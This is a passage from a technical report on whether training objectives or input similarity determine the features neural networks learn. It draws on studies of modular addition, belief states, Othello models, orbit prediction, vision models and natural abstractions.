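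This threshold applies to the dictionary, but the model may represent many concepts that fall below it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A concept without its own latent may also be represented by a combination of others. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

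The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that dictionaries can miss rare features even when the data contain them. A dictionary may also miss features because of how it reads the layer. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features to read every possible combination of them, while methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each input need a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder doesn't do this search, so it could miss features that a more powerful method would recover from the same layer.

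The toy model nevertheless suggests that language models may drop rare features too. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka of narrow networks trained to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. The critical width followed the same $E\log(n/E)$ rule. This is only indirect evidence of a limit in the model itself, because the loss doesn't show which features are missing.

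Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two limits because they trained their dictionaries on text very similar to the model's training data. A concept that was rare in one was therefore also rare in the other. Training a new dictionary on text that mentions such concepts often, without changing the model, would help distinguish the two limits. If a latent for a borough then appeared, the model must already have represented the borough in some form, and the original dictionary had missed it.

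## Arithmetic and sequence tasks whose relevant distinctions are known

For some artificial tasks, researchers can list all the distinctions between inputs that matter to the training objective, which nobody can do for a large language model. A network that adds two numbers must give the same output for all pairs with the same sum. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game must make the same predictions for any two games that have reached the same position. Researchers can work out these groupings before training, then check whether the network has learned them or has instead grouped inputs by their raw similarity.

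### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with $p=113$. They gave it each number as a one-hot code, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's place and zeros elsewhere. All pairs of codes are equally far apart, so the code for 5 is no closer to the code for 6 than to the code for 90.

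Input similarity is even less helpful for pairs of numbers. If we represent each pair by putting its two numbers' codes side by side, pairs that share a number in the same place are closer than pairs that don't. Two different pairs with the same sum never share a number in the same place, because either number and the sum determine the other. The pairs that the objective treats as equivalent are therefore among the farthest apart.

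The trained network solved the task by placing the numbers on circles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Take $p=5$, $k=1$ and the sum 3 + 4, where each step is 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The standard identities for the sum of two angles give

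$$\cos(216^\circ+288^\circ)=(-0.81)(0.31)-(-0.59)(-0.95)=-0.81,$$
$$\sin(216^\circ+288^\circ)=(-0.59)(0.31)+(-0.81)(-0.95)=0.59.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(72^\circ\,(3+4-c))$:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

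With $p=113$, two wrong answers score above 0.998 at any single frequency. Adding the scores from several frequencies better separates the correct answer from the wrong ones, because a wrong answer that scores close to it at one frequency usually doesn't at another. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies. A sum of cosines like those in the table explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

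The network in the previous section arranged the months in a circle because neighbouring months often appear together in text. Here, the training set was a random 30% of all pairs, so co-occurrence can't explain the circular arrangement. Only the targets contained the cyclical order, so the objective must have produced the circle.

### Why sines and cosines form

A network can also fit the training pairs by memorising them, and the networks in this study did so first. They soon classified every training pair correctly but did badly on the other pairs. They generalised only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the circular features had been growing gradually before the jump in accuracy, and that weight decay then removed the memorised solution. Without regularisation, grokking didn't occur. Low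 training error therefore wasn't enough to select the circular features.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain this selection by the size of the margin. If $f_c(a,b)$ is the network's score for answer $c$, the margin is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one, on whichever pair has the smallest lead:

$$\min_{a,b}\left[f_{a+b}(a,b)-\max_{c\neq a+b}f_c(a,b)\right].$$

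Larger weights can increase any positive margin, so a fair comparison requires weights of the same total size. Earlier work proved that as a small weight penalty added to the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, the best solution's margin approaches the largest possible for weights of its size.

Morwani and colleagues worked out what this largest-margin solution looks like for a network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function. Each hidden unit has a weight $u_a$ for the first number, a weight $v_b$ for the second and a weight $w_c$ for each answer, and contributes $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the score. Any list of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If $\hat u(j)$, $\hat v(j)$ and $\hat w(j)$ are the strengths of frequency $j$ in the three lists, the unit's average contribution to a closely related margin is proportional to

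$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths, while the contribution is a sum of products of three strengths, so a unit contributes most when it puts all its weight into one frequency. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and each product by a factor of $2\sqrt2$, so the two products together give only 71% of the original contribution.

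According to the theorem, every active unit in a maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency if the network is wide enough, and every frequency is used by at least one unit. Other weights can solve the task without this structure, but they have a smaller margin. This is another case supporting Braun and colleagues' argument that task error alone does not determine the features, while a weight penalty can narrow them down.

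For $p=113$, the theorem predicts all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. The theorem assumes a squaring activation and an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the units' weight sizes. In networks that met these assumptions, nearly all of each unit's strength was in one frequency, compared with around 90% in networks with ReLU and ordinary weight decay. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers learn substantially fewer frequencies than fully connected networks, and that changing the training settings can lead to different circuits. So the objective explains why the features are periodic, but the frequencies also depend on the network and the training settings.

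These features also leave a lot of irrelevant variation in the hidden layer. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a "Fourier fraction", the share of a layer's variance that depends only on $a+b$. We can calculate it for an ideal unit from the theorem. Ignoring its overall scale, the unit computes $(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)^2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, each shifted by some constant. This equals

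$$1+\tfrac12\cos2\alpha+\tfrac12\cos2\beta+\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

Over all pairs, the sum $a+b$ accounts for 40% of the variance, the difference $a-b$ for another 40%, and each number alone for 10%. The Fourier fraction is therefore 0.4, although the solution has the largest possible margin. The readout weights cancel the other 60%. These irrelevant features are by-products of how the unit calculates the sum and don't come from input similarity.

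### Belief states

In sequence prediction, unlike in modular addition, a distinction may matter to a later token even if it makes no difference to the next one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* using hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move.

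An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state, but can give each state a probability. This list of probabilities is the belief state, $\eta$. For each token $x$, let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contain the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1.

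One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. State $S_0$ always emits a 0, $S_1$ always emits a 1, and $S_R$ emits either with equal probability before the cycle begins again. Suppose we start with a probability of 1/3 for each state and see a 1. It could have come from $S_1$, which has weight 1/3 and leads to $S_R$, or from $S_R$, which has weight 1/6 and leads to $S_0$. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a new belief of 2/3 for $S_R$ and 1/3 for $S_0$. If we then see a 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 for $S_0$ and 1/2 for $S_1$. The table compares this belief with two others:

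| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance of another 0 after that 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but lead to different predictions one token later. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next token would merge them. A recurrent network that did this would lose information it needs later. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious that it must distinguish the beliefs.

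### Where transformers represent belief states

Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on such sequences, then fitted a linear map from the networks' activity to the correct belief states.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the last layer's activations closely recovered this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the pattern disappear, so the linear map hadn't simply imposed it.

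However, Mess3 can't show whether the network represents more than its next prediction, because contexts with similar belief states also have similar next-token probabilities. A second process can, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token distribution. In this process, two random digits precede a third that is 1 only if they differ. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token distributions explained 31%.

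These figures come from the activity of all layers combined. No single layer, including the last, represented the belief states well. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer only has to produce the next token, so a network can discard the other distinctions by that point. On this account, the immediate target determines what the last layer has to keep, while the network as a whole also keeps what later targets need.

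Combining layers gives the regression more input variables, so one would expect some improvement in the fit anyway. Still, the fit improved as the network's predictions did, which chance alone wouldn't explain. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these belief states. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation.

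Contexts that end in the same few tokens often have similar belief states, so a network could produce some of this geometry by tracking recent tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore compares large language models with predictors that use only the last $k$ tokens. In the theory presented in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), two contexts have nearby representations when they lead to similar predictions about the whole future, even if their tokens differ.

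*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a student model on text closer to ordinary language, generated under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map could read the belief state from the student's activity, though the result was noisier than an ideal observer's belief state. The variance explained was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen all eight states as often but had not learned how one follows another. The researchers attribute this difference to the student learning the order of the states. Most of the apparent belief state could therefore come from recognising the current state in the text.

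### Boards in Othello models

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a piece so that it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole board, but the models discussed here receive only the list of squares played so far.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), nonlinear probes had an error of 26.2% on a randomly initialised network and 1.7% on the trained one, while linear probes did little better than chance. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they classify each piece by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to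 the opponent, rather than by colour.

This fits the training objective. If every piece changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same, so predicting them depends on who owns each piece. Colour can be calculated only by combining ownership with whose turn it is, which is an XOR problem.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a baseline that uses the placement of pieces but doesn't calculate which ones change colour. The linear probe for colour was 74.5% accurate, below the baseline, so this result gives no evidence that the network tracks those changes. The linear probe for ownership was 98.6% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

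Interventions show that the model uses this information. In the original study, the researchers changed the activity until the probe's output showed a board with one altered square. The later study did this by adding a single direction for that square at every layer. According to the summary of the results in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. In *MetaOthello* (2026), models trained on two variants of the game responded about equally well to changes along either variant's board directions, although the same moves can produce different boards under the two sets of rules. The models therefore seem to use much of the same representation for both games.

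### Carrying the board into new tasks

A model can use a board representation to predict moves and still not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by assigning every true state, such as an Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1 and briefly training the model to predict these labels from 100 examples. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the model's answers on new inputs.

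The first score measures how consistently the model gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state, as it always should. The second measures how well it distinguishes inputs in different states, which should often get different answers. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table gives the results for transformers on Othello and on a simpler task, in which a marker moves left, right or not at all along a line of five positions.

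| Task | Earlier training | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions | Next-token prediction | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Next-token prediction | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, yet it was no better than one without pretraining at treating identical boards alike. The four other architectures, which were recurrent or related to recurrent networks, did improve on this measure, from scores between 0.23 and 0.47 to scores between 0.56 and 0.68.

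Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models grouped states by which next tokens were legal. On the line, for example, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing states that allowed the same moves and 0.71 at distinguishing states that didn't. For Othello boards, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five architectures showed a significant difference in the same direction. When the researchers trained a model to output the board itself, its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the true board.

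This is evidence that the immediate target affects which states a model merges, but that effect can't explain most of the low Othello score. The overall score, 0.624, is almost identical to the 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves must have been a very small share of the comparisons. States with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways. On the line, for example, the three middle positions are closer together on average than positions that allow different moves.

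### What each Othello test measures

The probe results and the new-task results can both be correct. If a probe is 98.6% accurate on each of 64 squares and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 41% of the time. The random labels depend on the whole board, so one wrong square can lead to the wrong label.

The random labels also make the second score hard to interpret. A network that represented every square perfectly might still give similar boards the same answer, because it has seen only 100 examples and similar inputs usually have similar outputs. Many boards in the Othello test were alike, because all the test sequences were reorderings of one ten-move opening or parts of those reorderings. With 500 examples, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for respecting them fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

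The first score is stronger evidence for the input-similarity account, which predicts that networks retain details the task does not require. If the model had represented only the board, it would have given identical answers whenever two orders of moves led to the same position. Its answers differed, so it must have retained something about the order, although the order does not affect which future moves are legal.

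Pretraining did help on tasks with less arbitrary labels. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at judging which colour had more pieces, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at judging which half of the board had more black pieces. The model therefore carried useful information about the board into new tasks, even though its predictions didn't depend on the board alone.

### Why squares that don't affect the next move are represented

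Othello models represent even squares that have no effect on the next legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how this happens by splitting the gradient at a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position. The pre-cached part comes from later positions that read the representation through attention. The shared part comes from every other route. It matters because a transformer uses the same weights at all positions, so a feature that helps at one position can appear at another where it doesn't help.

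They first blocked these routes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. When they blocked both indirect routes, probes for features that weren't yet needed became much less accurate. They then estimated how much each part had moved the features of an Othello model towards their final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
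|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part had no clear effect, and most of the influence came from shared weights. The total influence was smaller, and probes decoded these squares less accurately. Rofin and colleagues use this result to explain why Othello models have trouble with different boards that allow the same moves, since such boards differ only in squares that lack direct training. On this explanation, a model learns features that seem irrelevant at one position because the objective rewards them at other positions.

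### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

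The objective doesn't require the model to represent force, because each planet follows an ellipse and a model can predict its next position by continuing the curve. But in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the input format also made Newton's law hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. As in modular addition, neighbouring values began with unrelated codes. The network partly recovered their order during training, but a linear map from its codes to the true coordinates reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. This is too imprecise to calculate distances well, or the forces that depend on them.

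In a simpler task with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues measured how the unexplained variance depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of intervals $V$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, when the number of intervals doubles, a network needs about 2.2 times as much data to recover the order equally well. The objective can produce a similarity structure that the input codes lack, as it did for the 113 numbers, but this may take a lot of data.

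Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep errors from accumulating. These transformers predicted orbits better than those that used tokens. Because the change also replaced cross-entropy with a squared-error loss, the improvement can't be attributed to input similarity alone.

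They also varied how many earlier positions the network could read. Networks that could read many fitted ellipses to the path, much as Kepler had done, while those that could read only a few developed representations of the force. Both were trained to predict the next position, so the part of the input available to a network can determine which features it uses to predict the same target.

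## Models trained on the same data with different objectives

Researchers can train one architecture on the same photographs with different objectives and compare the features it learns. This comparison is useful because they can't list all the task-relevant distinctions in a million photographs, as they can for modular addition or Othello. If the features differ more between objectives than between repeated runs with the same objective, the objective must be responsible. If not, either the images determine the features or the objectives reward the same distinctions.

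Image networks suit this test because researchers train them with several different objectives. A supervised objective rewards a network for predicting the label a person gave each image. A contrastive objective rewards it for giving two altered copies of one image similar representations while keeping those of different images apart. CLIP models use a contrastive objective that matches images with their captions. A reconstruction objective rewards a network for rebuilding an image from an incomplete or corrupted version.

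### Changing only the objective

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 models, including several groups of models that differ mainly in one respect. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, computed a similarity matrix from its last layer before the output, and broke that matrix down into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for pictures of animals and another for pictures with a certain texture.

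They gave each dimension a universality score, which measures how closely it matches its counterparts in the other models, corrected for chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means every model has the same dimension. The table shows their controlled comparisons. The effect size $\omega^2$ estimates how much of the variation between models the listed factor explains, and the $p$-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

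| What differed | What stayed the same | Models | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task | ResNet-50, same images | 23 | $\omega^2=0.60$, $p<0.001$ |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | $p=0.065$ |
| Images alone, captions, or both | Transformers, same images | 9 | $\omega^2=0.38$, $p=0.43$ |
| Architecture | ImageNet labels | 64 | $\omega^2=0.07$, $p=0.33$ |
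| Smaller or larger ImageNet | Architecture family | 12 | $p>0.99$ |

The networks in the first row come from Taskonomy, a benchmark that trains the same architecture on the same images for many different tasks. Those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Networks trained on three-dimensional and geometric tasks came next, followed by those trained on two-dimensional tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images scored lowest.

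Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their data support this but don't show that the objective is unimportant. The largest estimated effect in the table comes from changing the task alone. The estimate for captions is also large, but nine models are too few to distinguish it from chance.

Universality also measures only how common a model's features are among the other models, so equal average scores don't show that two objectives produced the same features. The two sets of features could be entirely different but equally common.

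All the Taskonomy networks had low scores. The averages for each kind of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the tasks. But these networks were also trained on different images than most of the others, which could also explain their low scores.

The features that models share tend to concern what an object is. People who labelled a sample of the dimensions judged 80% of the most universal ones to be at least partly about meaning. They found no clear visual or semantic pattern in 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. Differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variance in the top tenth of all dimensions by universality, while differences within categories accounted for about 71% in the bottom tenth.

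The models still differed considerably. The highest score for any dimension was 0.54, or 64% of the agreement between separate decompositions of the same model. Universal dimensions also contributed no more to a model's similarity matrix than the others (the typical correlation within a model was 0.08). A large part of each model's representation is therefore unique to that model, or at least uncommon.

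### Matching the brain and matching other models

Most of the 162 models came from a study by Conwell and colleagues (2024), who examined how architecture, objective and training images affect how well a network matches human visual cortex. Mahner and colleagues cite it as one of the studies in which the objective and training data often mattered more than architecture for how well networks matched brains and behaviour.

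*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data can predict brain activity about equally well while organising their intermediate layers very differently. CLIP's layers followed the order of the brain's visual areas, while the layers of networks trained to classify images or divide them into regions followed it only partly.

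The task can also affect which layer best matches a brain area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares recordings from two visual areas in macaques, V1 and the later area V4, with networks that have the same architecture but were trained on different tasks. For most tasks, the layer that best matched V4 was higher than the one that best matched V1. But the same layer best matched both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points, so the architecture alone didn't produce the difference between V1 and V4 seen with most tasks.

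Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether two models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. They measured the similarity of every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the pairs' similarities on one dataset with those on another. This correlation can be high even when some pairs are much less similar on the second dataset. For example, if three pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on photographs of animals and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on medical images, the correlation is 1.

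Across all datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between supervised models and models trained with captions. Architecture made little difference. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which may be missing from a new dataset. They also mention that they usually took the self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, perhaps one further from the model's task, which could explain part of the result.

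These 64 models differed in more than their objectives. For example, every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised, and only models trained with captions used the largest datasets. The objective was the best predictor of consistency, but this study gives weaker evidence than Taskonomy that the objective was the cause.

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of the objective partly because they measure different things. Conwell and colleagues measured how well models match a brain, Ciernik and colleagues how stable the similarities between models are, and Mahner and colleagues how often individual features recur. For instance, models trained with captions had very similar representations, but the most stable similarities were among self-supervised models. Changing the objective can affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

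### Face-selective units

Some regions of the human brain respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers have long debated whether such regions need a mechanism or task devoted to faces. In neural networks, they can remove the task and see whether similar units still form.

According to *A tale of two lexica*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each performed worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* adds that a single network trained on both tasks spontaneously developed specialised processing like the brain's. The separate networks differed in both their images and their labels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The single network shows that specialisation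 doesn't require separate pathways.

*Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) examined the tendency to see faces in inanimate objects. Gupta and Dobs trained networks on different combinations of recognising and detecting faces and objects, then compared the networks with human behaviour and brain recordings. The human-like tendency emerged in networks optimised for both faces and objects, which supports their view that it comes from the need to recognise both.

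Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without category labels. They used Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that they treat as contrastive. They then looked for selective units the way neuroscientists look for selective brain regions, by comparing responses to pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects.

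The network had units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and their selectivity held on a separate set of pictures. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained AlexNet. The untrained network's selectivity was also much weaker and didn't hold on the second set.

The untrained network is an important control because Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) had found face-selective units in an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*). Those units presumably preferred faces because face photographs look alike. Prince and colleagues' results suggest that training makes the preference stronger and more reliable.

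Prince and colleagues trained a linear readout to identify the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the network's frozen representation, then set the activity of each group of selective units to zero to find out what it contributes. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the readout's top five. Silencing the face-selective units reduced accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most. Silencing the scene-selective units slightly raised accuracy on those same ten categories.

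ImageNet has no "face" category, but silencing the face-selective units reduced accuracy on some categories much more than on others. The most affected included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. Silencing the same number of random units affected all categories to a similar degree. The readout therefore relied on different units for different kinds of image. But Prince and colleagues trained the readout with labels, so this experiment doesn't show how much the units help with the original self-supervised task.

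The face-selective units also predicted activity in one of the brain's face areas with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify people. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports a similar advantage for varied training images over faces alone, with the architecture held fixed. In both cases the labels or the objective changed along with the images, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the images.

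*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) tested whether selective units in self-supervised networks share the known preferences of the brain's face and scene areas, such as those for curved shapes, living things and objects of a certain size. The units reproduced most of these preferences. Much of what distinguishes these brain areas can therefore arise without training to recognise faces or scenes.

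### Why training without labels still sets a task

Although Barlow Twins uses no labels, it has a precise training objective. It makes two copies of each image and alters them at random, for example by cropping or recolouring them. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over many images, between output $i$ for the first copy and output $j$ for the second. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2.$$

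The first term is lowest when each output has the same value for both copies. The second term penalizes redundancy between outputs, so the network must learn many properties that the alterations leave unchanged.

The alterations, called augmentations, determine which properties those are. Take the four inputs from the start of the report, with attributes A and B, and suppose that augmentation replaces A with a random value in each copy. An output that encodes A then has a correlation of 0 between copies and adds 1 to the first term, while an output that encodes B has a correlation of 1 and adds nothing. If augmentation randomised B instead, the first term would favour keeping A and discarding B. Without augmentation, the copies would be identical, and the first term would favour neither attribute.

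The choice of augmentations therefore provides some of the information that labels would. If the augmented copies of a photograph differ in colour but not in shape, the objective rewards the network for encoding shape and ignoring colour. People choose the augmentations, usually with some idea of which differences between photographs matter.

The difference between a face and a landscape is task-relevant, in this report's sense, for such a network because it survives most crops and changes of colour and helps to tell images apart. Category-selective units that form without category labels are therefore consistent with the objective-based account, but they rule out the narrower claim that a network needs category labels to develop such units.

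Prince and colleagues emphasise that a contrastive network's features also depend on its visual "diet", the images it is trained on. A network trained only on faces would have to tell its images apart by the differences between faces. In ImageNet, faces and scenes differ enough from other images for separate units to be useful.

Prince and colleagues also found category-selective units in AlexNets trained on ImageNet with another contrastive objective and with ordinary labels, although the second contrastive network had fewer units selective for bodies. As they point out, telling 1,000 categories apart also requires a network to separate many kinds of image. The three objectives therefore reward many of the same distinctions despite their different formulas, so the similar results do not show that the objective makes little difference.

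### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general reason why different systems might learn the same features. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a fairly small set of high-level properties can summarise the world well, and that many different learning systems will come to use those properties.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into two parts. The universality hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions, from a roughly discrete set. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions depend on information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system.

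One of their examples is a rotating gear. Anyone can estimate its rotation speed from the movement of almost any small patch. But no one can work out the exact motion of a single atom from a distant patch, and that motion hardly affects anything elsewhere. So a system that needs to predict the gear's behavior has good reason to track the rotation speed and ignore the atom, whatever the system's goal.

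On this view, the objective still determines which features a network learns, but most objectives in the same world select similar features. Redundancy can also make a property prominent in the raw input. Suppose 100 measurements each equal a shared quantity with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 1. The variance is then 101 along the shared direction and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. A network that only preserved input similarity would represent the shared quantity strongly, and so would one trained to predict distant parts of the system. Finding the feature in both networks therefore wouldn't show whether the objective or input similarity determines which features networks learn.

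Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that abstractions are natural in some sense and consider much of the hypothesis plausible. Their main criticism is that the existing theorems don't establish its central claims: that different systems will learn the same abstractions, that these abstractions form a discrete set, and that redundant information amounts to a short summary. Wentworth's "telephone theorem", for example, describes what information survives as a message passes through an unlimited number of stages, but most useful abstractions work over limited distances. A gear's speed matters nearby but not very far away.

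Another objection is that redundancy depends on how one describes the system. Suppose two particles move together, their midpoint has variance 1, and half the distance between them varies independently with variance 0.1. Their positions then have a correlation of $(1-0.1)/(1+0.1)$, or about 0.82, so each gives information about the other. But we can also describe the system by the midpoint and the distance between the particles, which share no information. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory has no rule for choosing the right one.

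The theory also measures information regardless of how a system encodes it. If one network stored a concept in a form that another couldn't feasibly decode, the two could contain the same information without recognisably similar features. As Chan, Lang and Jenner note, the hope that AI systems will share human concepts depends on translation between the two being reasonably easy.

They describe the evidence from neural networks as mixed. Image networks often develop similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But the language model BERT generalises differently after different training runs, and networks that learn the same mathematical operations can acquire different representations in a different order, even with the same architecture and data order. When they wrote their critique, nearly two years after Wentworth announced plans to test the hypothesis, his own project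 had not produced a major empirical test.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal that is easier to test. It argues that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Its most striking evidence comes from comparing vision models, which learn from pixels, with language models, which learn from words. The larger the models are, the more closely the two kinds match in which items they represent as similar.

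Raw input similarity alone can't easily explain this agreement between image and text models. Two photographs of a beach may have quite different pixels, and their captions may share few words, yet an image model can represent the photographs similarly and a text model can do the same for the captions. But the captions describe the photographs, and people chose what to photograph and what to write. Images and text may therefore share a structure that partly reflects human interests.

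Huh and colleagues also suggest what the shared model might look like. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they propose that the inner product of the representations of two events $a$ and $b$ reproduces their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

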